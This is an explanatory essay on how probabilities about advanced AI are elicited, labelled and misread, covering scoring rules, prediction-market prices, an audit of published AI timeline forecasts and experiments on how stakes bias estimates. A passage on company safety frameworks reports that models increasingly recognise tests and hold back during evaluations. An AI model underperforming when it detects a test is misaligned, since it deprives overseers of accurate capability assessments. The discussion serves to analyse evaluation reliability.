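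Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the probability we infer from a person's choices depends on what we assume has a constant value. Their example used two currencies. With made-up exchange rates, suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen in one case and 200 yen in another, and a trader is indifferent between receiving $1 in the first case and $1 in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the cases are equally likely. But she is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second, so if a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the first case is twice as likely. Her choices fit a probability of 50% or 67% for the first case equally well, and choosing between these requires a further assumption about what money is worth to her.

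### What scoring rules fix

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting her true credence. A common one gives a score of 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the probability she reports and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, apply it to an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report scores 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% scores 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75. People who like risk err in the other direction, and *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites an early result in which a risk-seeking forecaster reports a very sharp distribution.

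If researchers know how the forecaster values money, they can change the payments or correct her report to account for it. If they don't, they can pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize, with a better score raising her chance. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, a dislike of risk no longer gives her a reason to report something near 50%. She might still use her report to hedge against another decision that depends on the same event, so *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) suggests paying for only the report or the decision, picked at random.

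An experimenter can't do this with Nadia's shares. If the prize is worth a fifth as much to her when AI comes early, the quadratic rule, paid in chances of winning, gives her the best result when she reports

r = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

This is the formula for q, so she reports 5%, the same as her betting price. Proper scoring rules remove the incentive to misreport caused by a badly designed payment, but they can't remove the effect of her other stakes.

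Forecasters may also care what other people do with their forecasts. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers an expert who will be affected by the decision her forecast informs. Ordinary scoring rules usually leave her with an incentive to misreport. Boutilier designs payments that offset this incentive, but designing them requires knowing something about her interests. For example, a forecaster who wants officials to prepare, and thinks they will ignore any probability below 30%, has a reason to report 30% when she believes 20%. A modest prize for accuracy is unlikely to outweigh that reason.

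### Market prices

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and journalists commonly report a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. But a trader's willingness to buy depends on how much she values money as well as on her credence, and the price combines the trades of people who disagree.

Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a market's price only loosely constrains its traders' average credence, even if every trader cares only about expected profit. Suppose traders have equal budgets and the Yes contract on early AI costs 20 cents. A trader who spends $100 gets 500 Yes contracts, or 125 No contracts at 80 cents. The numbers of Yes and No contracts must match, so there are four No buyers for every Yes buyer. One fifth of the traders therefore have credences above 20%, and four fifths below. The average credence could be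 as low as 4%, if the optimists are all near 20% and the pessimists near zero, or as high as 36%, if the optimists are near certainty and the pessimists near 20%.

*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* replies that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models, though how close depends on traders' risk aversion and the spread of their beliefs. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) responds to an earlier version of Manski's paper that the price only needs to be a good predictor, not the average belief, and that Manski offered no better predictor. This is a fair defence of consulting markets, but it doesn't support the claim that traders *think* AI is 20% likely to come early. In the model of *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022), the price settles at a value that depends on the traders' initial wealth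 and attitudes to risk as well as on their beliefs.

Contracts on advanced AI have a further problem, because the event could change the value of money for everyone who trades on it. If all traders gave early arrival a 20% probability and expected a dollar to be worth half as much to them afterwards, the price would be about 11 cents. Adding more traders wouldn't move it closer to 20 cents. If most expected to lose their jobs, the price would be above 20 cents. A reader can't tell from the price alone whether it is above or below the traders' probability.

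Betting odds also reflect how long traders must wait for their money. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the No side traded at around 96 cents. A buyer at that price would earn about 4.2% by locking up her money for most of a year, so she might not pay more than 96 cents even if she was certain of No. Someone who read the price as a probability would conclude that traders gave the Second Coming a 4% chance.

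Gebele and Matthes estimated this discount from contracts that stayed close to $1 for a long time. Near-certain contracts trade lower when settlement is further away, and correcting for the discount weakened this pattern by roughly 48–88%. They acknowledge that some of the measured discount may have been real doubt. Contracts on AI milestones often run for years, so a contract on early arrival may trade at a few cents largely because of the cost of waiting.

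Unlikely outcomes may be overpriced for other reasons too. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. But this is weak evidence for marking a 5-cent AI contract down to about 4%. The confidence interval for the 19.3-cent loss includes zero. Weighting every contract equally reduced the loss to 6.3 cents, and grouping related contracts by event turned it into a gain of 4.1 cents. For technology contracts, which drew only 1.1% of the money, the result also depended on the weighting.

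*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of inflation contracts on the exchange Kalshi, calls the distributions it recovers from prices "market-implied belief distributions", because prices also contain risk premiums, fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and out-of-date quotes. Anyone quoting an AI contract could similarly write "market-implied 20%, from a 20-cent price on this date, settling in 2030", and should give any credence of their own separately.

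### Betting as a check on loose talk

Betting still makes vague claims more precise. Bettors must agree on what counts as winning and by when, as Remmelt and Marcus did when they chose their three revenue figures, so the loser can't easily reinterpret the forecast later. Bettors also risk money. In the discussion of that bet, one person argued that small bets are cheap signals and that larger ones make people at least a little more serious. Another replied that the size matters relative to income, since $5,000 is a greater commitment for a student than for a rich trader.

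Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and that such people obviously would if they took their view seriously. The argument has some force against a person who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, wants to spend more now and can borrow cheaply, but few people fit that description. Colbourn has put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of having to repay the debts. Someone trying to prevent extinction may also have little use for luxuries. One commentator asked whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites because they made no extreme financial decisions.

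The blog Strange Loop Canon considers whether people worried about AI could trade in financial markets instead. Some reply that they already have, by buying Nvidia shares, but that is a bet that AI will be important, not that it will be deadly. The blog argues that anyone who expects to persuade others of the danger should expect prices to fall as they are persuaded, and could profit by betting on a crash beforehand. The trader might still run out of money before prices fell. The blog eventually agrees that people who expect catastrophe without warning have no bet available, since prices would not have time to react. These people can still stake their time and reputation.

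Another proposal is to bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on data centres. Worried bettors should value money more if the policy passes, because they would expect to live longer. A bettor who gives a moratorium a 10% chance and values money three times as much if it passes would pay up to 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, so her price would overstate her credence. One objector pointed out that if she wants the money to reduce the risk, it may be worth most when policies narrowly pass or fail, and much less when the danger is over or nothing can be done. She may then not know whether her price is above or below her credence.

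## How far published AI forecasts follow the conventions

Twelve forecasts and planning statements from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how well people follow these conventions. They were hand-picked for prominence and to cover research groups, an expert survey, a report for governments, AI companies and individual writers. The sample isn't representative because it leans towards people who argue about forecasting in public, who probably label their numbers better than most, and leaves out the many people who mention a date in an interview and never write it down.

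Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that they all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought this a little less than 50% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a review of the evidence on AI risk written for governments, and the table covers its executive summary.

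Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains three lectures he gave that November, speaking only for himself. *Broad timelines* quotes two statements that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made in early 2025. The remaining entries are Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and OpenAI's August 2026 warning about its model GPT-6 Astra.

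| Source | Probability | Final or independent? | Statistic or condition named? | Planning weight? | Leverage factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | "Likely" in 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher; 35–65% before 2028 for AI that can do all white-collar work | Final, after adjusting the models | Yes | No | No |
| Ord, *Broad timelines* | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Not labelled | Yes | No | In words |
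| Levin, *Timelines to what?* | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 | Defers to Greenblatt and says so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greenblatt's reply to Ord | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | Closer to independent, and says so | Yes | No | In words |
| Alexander, *My AI Opinions* | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Names the people he defers to | Yes | No | Partly |
| Zvi | Under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Not labelled | Yes | No | No |
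| Christiano and Wiblin | About 50% for an AI takeover | Not labelled | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so | Not asked | Yes | No | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | "Plausible" | No | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | "Plausible" by 2030 | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei | "Most likely" in 2026–2027 | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" | No | No | No | No |

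Eight of the twelve forecasts give a number or a numerical limit and make clear what it refers to. The four that use only words come from AI companies, a company's chief executive and a report for governments. Only Levin publishes a planning weight or a full set of leverage factors. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't need them because its survey makes no recommendations. They matter more for Greenblatt, Ord and AI Futures, who give advice based on their forecasts.

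### Where the labels run out

Lifland and colleagues keep model outputs apart from beliefs better than anyone else in the table. They report the date each method gives for a superhuman AI researcher, then state their final forecasts separately. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the latest estimate of how much AI is accelerating research.

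AI Futures Project calls these forecasts "all-things-considered", but it uses the phrase more narrowly than Aird does, to mean a forecast that includes adjustments on top of the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), Halstead lowered his model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because he thought the model left things out and was too confident. This adjustment corrects for model error, and a reader can't tell from it how far he moved towards people who disagree with him. The "35–65%" is also unclear. It probably spans the forecasters' separate estimates, but one person unsure of her own probability could write the same range.

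The title of the November post ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the forecast is only that a superhuman AI researcher will *likely* arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its authors urge companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown. Someone who gives 60% to arrival in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and 25% to a slowdown that would prevent it, should give 45% overall and so expect it *not* to happen in 2027. After the trouble over *AI 2027*, the authors had good reason to put the condition in the title.

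Zvi worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline rather than a possibility. He gave no planning weights but proposed two tests. A plan fails if it assumes that more time is available, or if it assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback. A plan that passes both tests depends less on exact weights, though few projects will pass both.

Ord gives a number for the effect of timing but describes the effect of neglectedness only in words. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so he reckons that a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Timing alone makes work that pays off immediately 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as valuable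 as an otherwise equal book, so neglectedness is the larger effect if it raises the value of that work by a factor of more than 1.25. Ord's wording is consistent with a factor of 1.3 as well as one of 5.

Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* after someone misinterpreted his beliefs. He gives three points on his distribution for when AI could do 90% of knowledge work, and separately puts his modal scenario in 2031, three years before his median. He also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project but prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, "partly for cowardly Outside View reasons".

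His figures for risk are easier to misread. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives "an additional 30% chance" that they permanently curtail its potential. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of cases, so the total is 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%, not 50%, assuming that AIs which want to eliminate humanity succeed. He also thinks an excellent alignment team with plenty of time would cut the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one. This is a leverage estimate for one kind of work, but he doesn't say how it varies with AI's arrival date.

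The expert panel's figures were used earlier to explain conditional forecasts. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, or roughly 20% and 60% without the condition. The question is unusual in asking whether more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. A panellist who expects her colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than the one when she expects AGI to exist.

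The panel's first report contained an error caused by a similar question, which asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. Someone who is sure that 30% of them will choose "rapid" should answer 30% for that option, even if she is sure that progress won't be rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised the report and its announcement after readers objected to how it had handled the question.

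### One person, several numbers

In November 2026 a journalist could have quoted Christiano at 10%, 33% or 50%:

- about 10% for an AI takeover next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*;
- one in three for superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down, in the summary by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*;
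- something like a coin flip for an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to Christiano and Wiblin.

The figures are compatible because they describe different events. If the first two share a condition, and a takeover next year would require such a superintelligence, together they imply about a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. Constantin's headline gives the 10% without any condition. It also identifies Christiano by his seat on OpenAI's board, which may lead readers to mistake his private estimate for the company's.

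Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, then passed on Christiano's dates. He had been warning that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), a repost of a news story, he said he would tell European leaders what he had heard at Christiano's lectures, that it might happen within 18 months. He made clear that the estimate was Christiano's, but the headline calls it an 18-month warning from the "Godfather of AI". Anyone who counts Hinton and Christiano as two experts who independently expect smarter-than-human AI within 18 months is counting Christiano's estimate twice.

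Amodei's statements are harder to interpret. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". "Most likely" could mean a probability above 50%, or only that those years were more likely than any others. "Possibly" fits the second reading better, and in that case his probability might have been 30%.

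Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction but asks for more precision. It first has to define "powerful AI" clearly enough for the prediction to be judged true or false, and then gives the prediction a probability of about 6%. If such AI hasn't arrived by early 2027, the 6% will look good, but supporters of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could still say that his "possibly" was right.

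### Action levels without a probability

AI companies often announce what they will do about a risk without saying how likely they think it is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels such as High and Critical, each of which requires certain safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, according to the system card (the safety document published with the model).

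Companies other than OpenAI also do this. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called the model its first at that level. It was more direct about the next version in November, concluding that both new models "meet the Critical threshold", as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

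"Treating as High" describes a decision, and like a planning weight it depends on stakes as well as probability. Suppose the safeguards reduce a model's usefulness by one unit, and releasing the model without them would do 20 units of harm if it is above the threshold. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, the company should apply them whenever its credence that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1/20, or 5%. An outsider who knows these figures can infer only that the credence is between 5% and 100%, and one who doesn't can infer even less.

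"Cannot rule out" conveys little more than that the credence is too high to ignore. It could mean 5% or 70%. If OpenAI was 5% confident on 7 August and 95% confident on 1 September, it must have seen evidence about 360 times as likely if the model was Critical as if it wasn't. If it started at 70%, evidence about eight times as likely would have been enough. Three weeks of testing would have overturned the company's view in the first case and mostly confirmed it in the second. The published wording fits both, so readers can't tell from it how well OpenAI can foresee its own models' abilities.

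The phrase "cannot rule out" is also hard to prove wrong. It would still have been accurate if OpenAI had decided in September that the model was below Critical. If a company published a probability each time, outsiders could check its record.

The system cards do contain percentages, but these are not credences. In one internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These figures are success rates on a set of tasks, not OpenAI's credence that the model is Critical or the chance that someone will use it for a serious attack. No model in the tests broke into a fully protected target.

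There are good reasons for the cautious wording. A rule to act unless the danger has been ruled out puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe, and staff can follow it without agreeing on a probability. The rule also makes sense when tests may miss what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

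How often models recognise a test and hold back affects how much a clean result should lower a company's credence. Suppose the company starts at 30% that a model is above a threshold, and its test wrongly flags 10% of models below it. If the test catches 90% of the models above the threshold, a clean result lowers the credence to about 5%. If it catches only 45%, because some models recognise the test and hold back, a clean result lowers the credence to about 21%, though the company could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" in either case.

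OpenAI could keep the rule and add the missing figures: "We are treating this model as High. We think it is about 20% likely to meet the threshold, and we would apply these safeguards at anything above 5%." Critics could then say whether they disagree about the model or about how bad a mistake would be. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the new restrictions hold back some legitimate security research. Companies may have legal reasons not to publish a credence, particularly a high one. But without it, neither the researchers who lose access nor the people the safeguards protect can judge whether the tradeoff is fair.

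### The case against publishing numbers

Some people think the four entries that use only words are right to do so. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that a 10% risk figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science", as Freedom Bunker reported. One critic of the AI Futures forecasts argued more narrowly that a modeller who can't name a reason to prefer 40 or 50 for some input shouldn't pick one, because the final distribution will then look more precise than the modeller's beliefs.

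In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction, and nothing else is similar enough to stand in. The second is to derive the probability from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. The third is to rely on personal judgement. They think most published figures are of this third kind, and that putting a number on a judgement makes it seem better founded than it is.

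They also doubt that a good record on other questions shows skill on this one. The usual quadratic scoring rule penalizes exaggerated small probabilities very little. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Her error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to her expected penalty. Saying 60% for an event whose true chance is 50% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. She could therefore win tournaments on ordinary questions while exaggerating every remote disaster by a factor of ten.

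They conclude that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they can examine, and that a stranger's intuition isn't such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The argument is strongest against the use of extinction probabilities to justify expensive laws. It is weaker against forecasts of arrival dates, such as Redwood Research's 6%, because they come true or fail within a few years and forecasters make enough of them to build a record. It is also weaker against individuals who state what they believe. Someone who hears Christiano call for AI companies to slow down can understand him better if she knows that he puts the chance of a takeover without precautions at about one half, even if she doesn't adopt his number.

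Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement either. If a safeguard costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 20, an official who rejects it is acting as if the risk were below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that she should choose measures that are worth having anyway. That works for cheap measures, but a moratorium on training large models would fail their test because it would be very costly if the risk were negligible, and yet it might be well worth it if the risk were 30%. To decide on a moratorium, officials need at least a rough idea of whether the risk is above some threshold. In their report, Bengio and colleagues hope that understanding the risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which also requires some estimate of likelihood. Narayanan advised on that report and Kapoor helped to write it, though it doesn't necessarily represent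 any contributor's views.

People can agree on a word for a probability without noticing that they mean different odds by it. A reader of AI Futures Project's clarification suggested that forecasters use standard terms, and pointed to the literature on "words of estimative probability", a phrase from a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst. In 1951 he and his colleagues had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. They had all approved the sentence, but when Kent later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. "Plausible" may be hiding as much disagreement in Google DeepMind's paper and in the *International AI Safety Report*, which applies the word to three incompatible futures, in which progress slows, continues at its current pace or speeds up dramatically.

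A forecaster who wants to avoid false precision does better to give a range than to give no estimate. Suppose she can say only that early arrival is between 10% and 40% likely, and that her work would be three times as useful if arrival is early than if it is late. Her planning weight on early arrival is then between 25% and 67%. If she would make the same choice at both ends of that range, she doesn't need a sharper estimate. If she wouldn't, her plans depend on a question she hasn't settled, and a single figure of 20% would have hidden that.

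## Evidence that stakes distort stated probabilities

Readers cannot tell from the label "probability" whether a forecaster's worry about the outcome has already raised the number. If it has, she counts part of the stakes twice when she sets her planning weight, and neither she nor her readers can see the error.

Nobody can directly check whether stakes distort an AI's stated probabilities, because the correct probabilities aren't known. Rain forecasts and laboratory experiments are better tests because researchers can compare the stated probabilities with known frequencies.

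### Rain forecasts and the cost-loss rule

Weather forecasting splits the work between two people. The forecaster gives the chance of rain, and each member of the public decides what to do about it. Suppose protection costs C whatever the weather, and going unprotected costs L if it rains. With a chance of rain p, going unprotected costs p × L on average, so protection is worth buying when

p > C / L

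This is the *cost-loss rule*, and the 5% threshold for AI safeguards in the previous section is an example. In the psychology doctoral thesis *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris (2009) imagines a man called Andy who would lose 10 units by carrying an umbrella and 100 by getting wet. Andy's threshold is 10%, so he takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. A neighbour in old clothes, who would lose only 20 units by getting wet, has a threshold of 50% and leaves his umbrella at home.

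The forecaster serves both men by saying 30%. If she said 55% out of concern for people like Andy, his decision would not change, and the neighbour would pay 10 units to avoid an average loss of 6.

Some forecasts from The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, ran too high. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 of its forecasts with rainfall records from 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right. If Andy had relied on the 20% forecasts, he would have carried his umbrella at a cost of 10 units to avoid an average loss of 5.5 units.

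The forecasters may have been trying to protect viewers, since people mind being soaked without warning more than carrying an umbrella for nothing. The pattern fits this explanation. Raising a 5% chance of rain to 20% changes what many people do, while raising 60% to 75% changes little, so a protective forecaster would inflate mainly the low numbers.

Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause, the channel's editing software. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying probabilities that would match the new description. It classified anything up to 29% as dry and apparently treated all dry probabilities as nearly the same.

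The longer-range forecasts also suggest that forecasts can overstate the chance of rain without a forecaster worrying about viewers. Staff rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts were 5.2 percentage points too high on average, the same as the same-day ones. The same-day forecasts were 8.6 points too high from April to September and 2.9 points too high in the rest of the year. Concern for viewers could explain this difference, since people make more outdoor plans in summer, but so could software that handled scattered thunderstorms badly.

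Later figures for The Weather Channel look better. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compares almost 13 million forecasts by the channel, another company and the US National Weather Service. In its table *TWC Southeast*, which covers 2008 to 2010, rain followed 17% of the channel's 20% forecasts, and in *TWC West* it followed 16%. These tables pool forecasts made up to nine days ahead, so they can't show whether the same-day problem had gone away. The National Weather Service's forecasts had no general lean towards rain, and three days ahead they were about six points too low on average. An earlier study, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), followed the National Weather Service and the main media forecasters in Oklahoma City for about a year and found no clear best forecaster.

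The best-known case of inflated probabilities is therefore weak evidence about stakes. It is also a poor guide to AI forecasting, because AI forecasters usually plan around their own numbers, whereas the cost-loss rule separates the forecaster from the decision-maker. AI forecasters also get little feedback, which makes errors harder to detect. The Weather Channel's error was visible because it had issued 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20%. Under Bickel and Kim's test, that many honest forecasts should come true between about 18.5% and 21.5% of the time. With 40 forecasts, the fewest they would analyse, the range is 4% to 36%, so a rate of 5.5% would have passed.

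### Whether bad outcomes seem likelier

Two other groups of professionals seem to overestimate the probability of bad outcomes. Harris cites studies in which weather forecasters did this for severe weather and radiographers did it for malignant tumours. But these outcomes are also rare, and people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events even when nothing is at stake. To isolate the effect of severity, an experimenter has to hold the true probability fixed and change only how bad the outcome is.

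*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether the severity of an outcome affects how likely people say it is, and Harris's thesis gives the details. Participants saw grids of 2,236 cells, each standing for an apple tree, with the bad trees in yellow. One group read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there. The other group read that the fruit was sour. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which under 5%, half, and over 90% of the trees were yellow, and estimated the chance that the girl would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

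The group that read about poison gave higher estimates. The result held in a second study and in a third that used new colours, new proportions and more closely matched stories. The effect was small. The reported statistics imply that severity raised the average estimate by about five percentage points in the first study and three in each of the others. People also overestimated the smallest probability when the apples were only sour, putting it at about 13% on average.

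The effect disappeared when Harris changed the story. In the new version, a bomber low on fuel had to drop its bomb on an area containing a river, where it would do no harm, and either a crowded city or empty fields. Participants gave about the same estimate of the chance that the bomb would miss the river in both cases. Two studies found this, although the first kept only 61 of its 100 participants after exclusions. The published article does not report either study.

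Harris suspected that control explained the difference. The farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could do anything about the bomb. In the next study, every participant read about poisonous apples. Some were told that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him decide, while others were told that he could do nothing more. The first group's estimates were about three points higher. A final study, about debris falling from training aircraft, found that severity raised estimates when the air force was still choosing a site but not when the site was settled. The difference between those two conditions was not statistically significant, so the evidence for control comes mostly from the fence study.

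Harris offers an explanation that Weber had developed in her 1994 review. When people are unsure of a quantity, and erring in one direction would be worse than erring in the other, they shade their estimate towards the less harmful error. Weber illustrates this with a vintage Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's estimate 70% of the weight yields $2,150. A buyer, who fears overpaying, might settle on $2,025 as the car's true price, while a seller might settle on $2,275. In the experiments behind the example, people asked for a car's true value leaned the same way, even though they were only advising a buyer or a seller.

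AI forecasters meet both of Weber's conditions. They are very unsure when advanced AI will arrive, and most think being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too early. They also forecast to influence decisions, as the participants who advised the farmer did. Unlike the orchard participants, who could see the answer the whole time, AI forecasters have nothing comparable to anchor their estimates, so the distortion could be larger than five points.

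The effect would have to be much larger to explain serious drift. A shift of three to five points would raise the forecast in the worked example from 20% to between 23% and 25%, still far below the forecaster's planning weight of 48%. It could raise her forecast further only if it recurred each time she revised it, which these experiments did not test.

People who are asked for a probability may shade what they say or what they believe, and labelling the number helps only with the first. In a 1966 experiment by Paul Slovic, participants lost money if a bag turned out to hold certain proportions of coloured chips, and some deliberately raised the probability they gave those bags to protect themselves. In a bargaining study by Bottom and Paese, buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the lowest or highest price the other side would accept. Their estimates leaned in their own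 favour although the other side never saw them. When the real limits came out, several still believed their own figures and decided that their opponents were lying. Harris thinks the orchard effect was also a distortion of belief but can't prove it. If so, a forecaster might sincerely label a distorted number as her credence.

Good outcomes had no similar effect. In one study, participants gave nearly the same estimate of the chance that an employee would pick a box whether it contained a diamond-encrusted watch worth £9,820 or a £9.99 paperweight. Three more studies with happier stories also found no effect. This evidence suggests that a forecaster who looks forward to advanced AI would be less prone to exaggerate its chances than one who fears it.

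Stakes can distort verbal probabilities more easily than numerical ones. Weber reports that people take "slight chance" to mean a higher probability for skin cancer than for an upset stomach when they consider the two equally common in their own case. Harris points out that the clearest such results came from a set of scenarios in which only the most severe, a flu shot with life-threatening side effects, required a decision. When "plausible" and "cannot rule out" describe severe outcomes to people who have decisions to make, readers may take them to mean a higher probability than the writers intended. Writers may still prefer words to numbers. In a survey that Weber cites, most people wanted to receive probabilities as numbers but give them as words, which let them avoid being caught in a precise mistake.

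### People who give two answers

The orchard participants gave only one number, so any worry about the girl could only affect that number. When researchers ask for both a belief and a choice, people can sometimes keep the two separate. In experiments by Kirkpatrick and Epstein, people who knew that two urns offered the same chance of winning still preferred to draw from one of them. Kirkpatrick and Epstein thought two mental systems produced two different probabilities. Weber found it simpler to say that people's probabilities were accurate and that a separate weighting affected their choices.

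She reaches the same view from other studies, in which people estimated probabilities with little distortion when asked directly. In one, Bar-Hillel and Budescu had people estimate proportions in a coloured grid when particular outcomes would win or lose them money. Participants did not consistently exaggerate the chances of a gain.

The weights people use in decisions can differ greatly from the probabilities they believe. In a gamble that Weber works through, a cautious person treats a 60% chance as if it were 36% and an optimistic person treats it as if it were 78%, though both may believe it is 60%. Someone who can count the balls in an urn would find it hard to believe in a different chance of winning, but an AI forecaster has no such count to check a belief against.

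The largest two-answer study on AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested a different separation, between what people think alone and what they think after hearing others. It ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) and half experts. Over four stages, they first forecast individually and then worked in teams, so the organisers had each person's forecasts from before and after the discussion.

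*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, particularly about AI in the long run, and that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, adds that few minds changed even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others.

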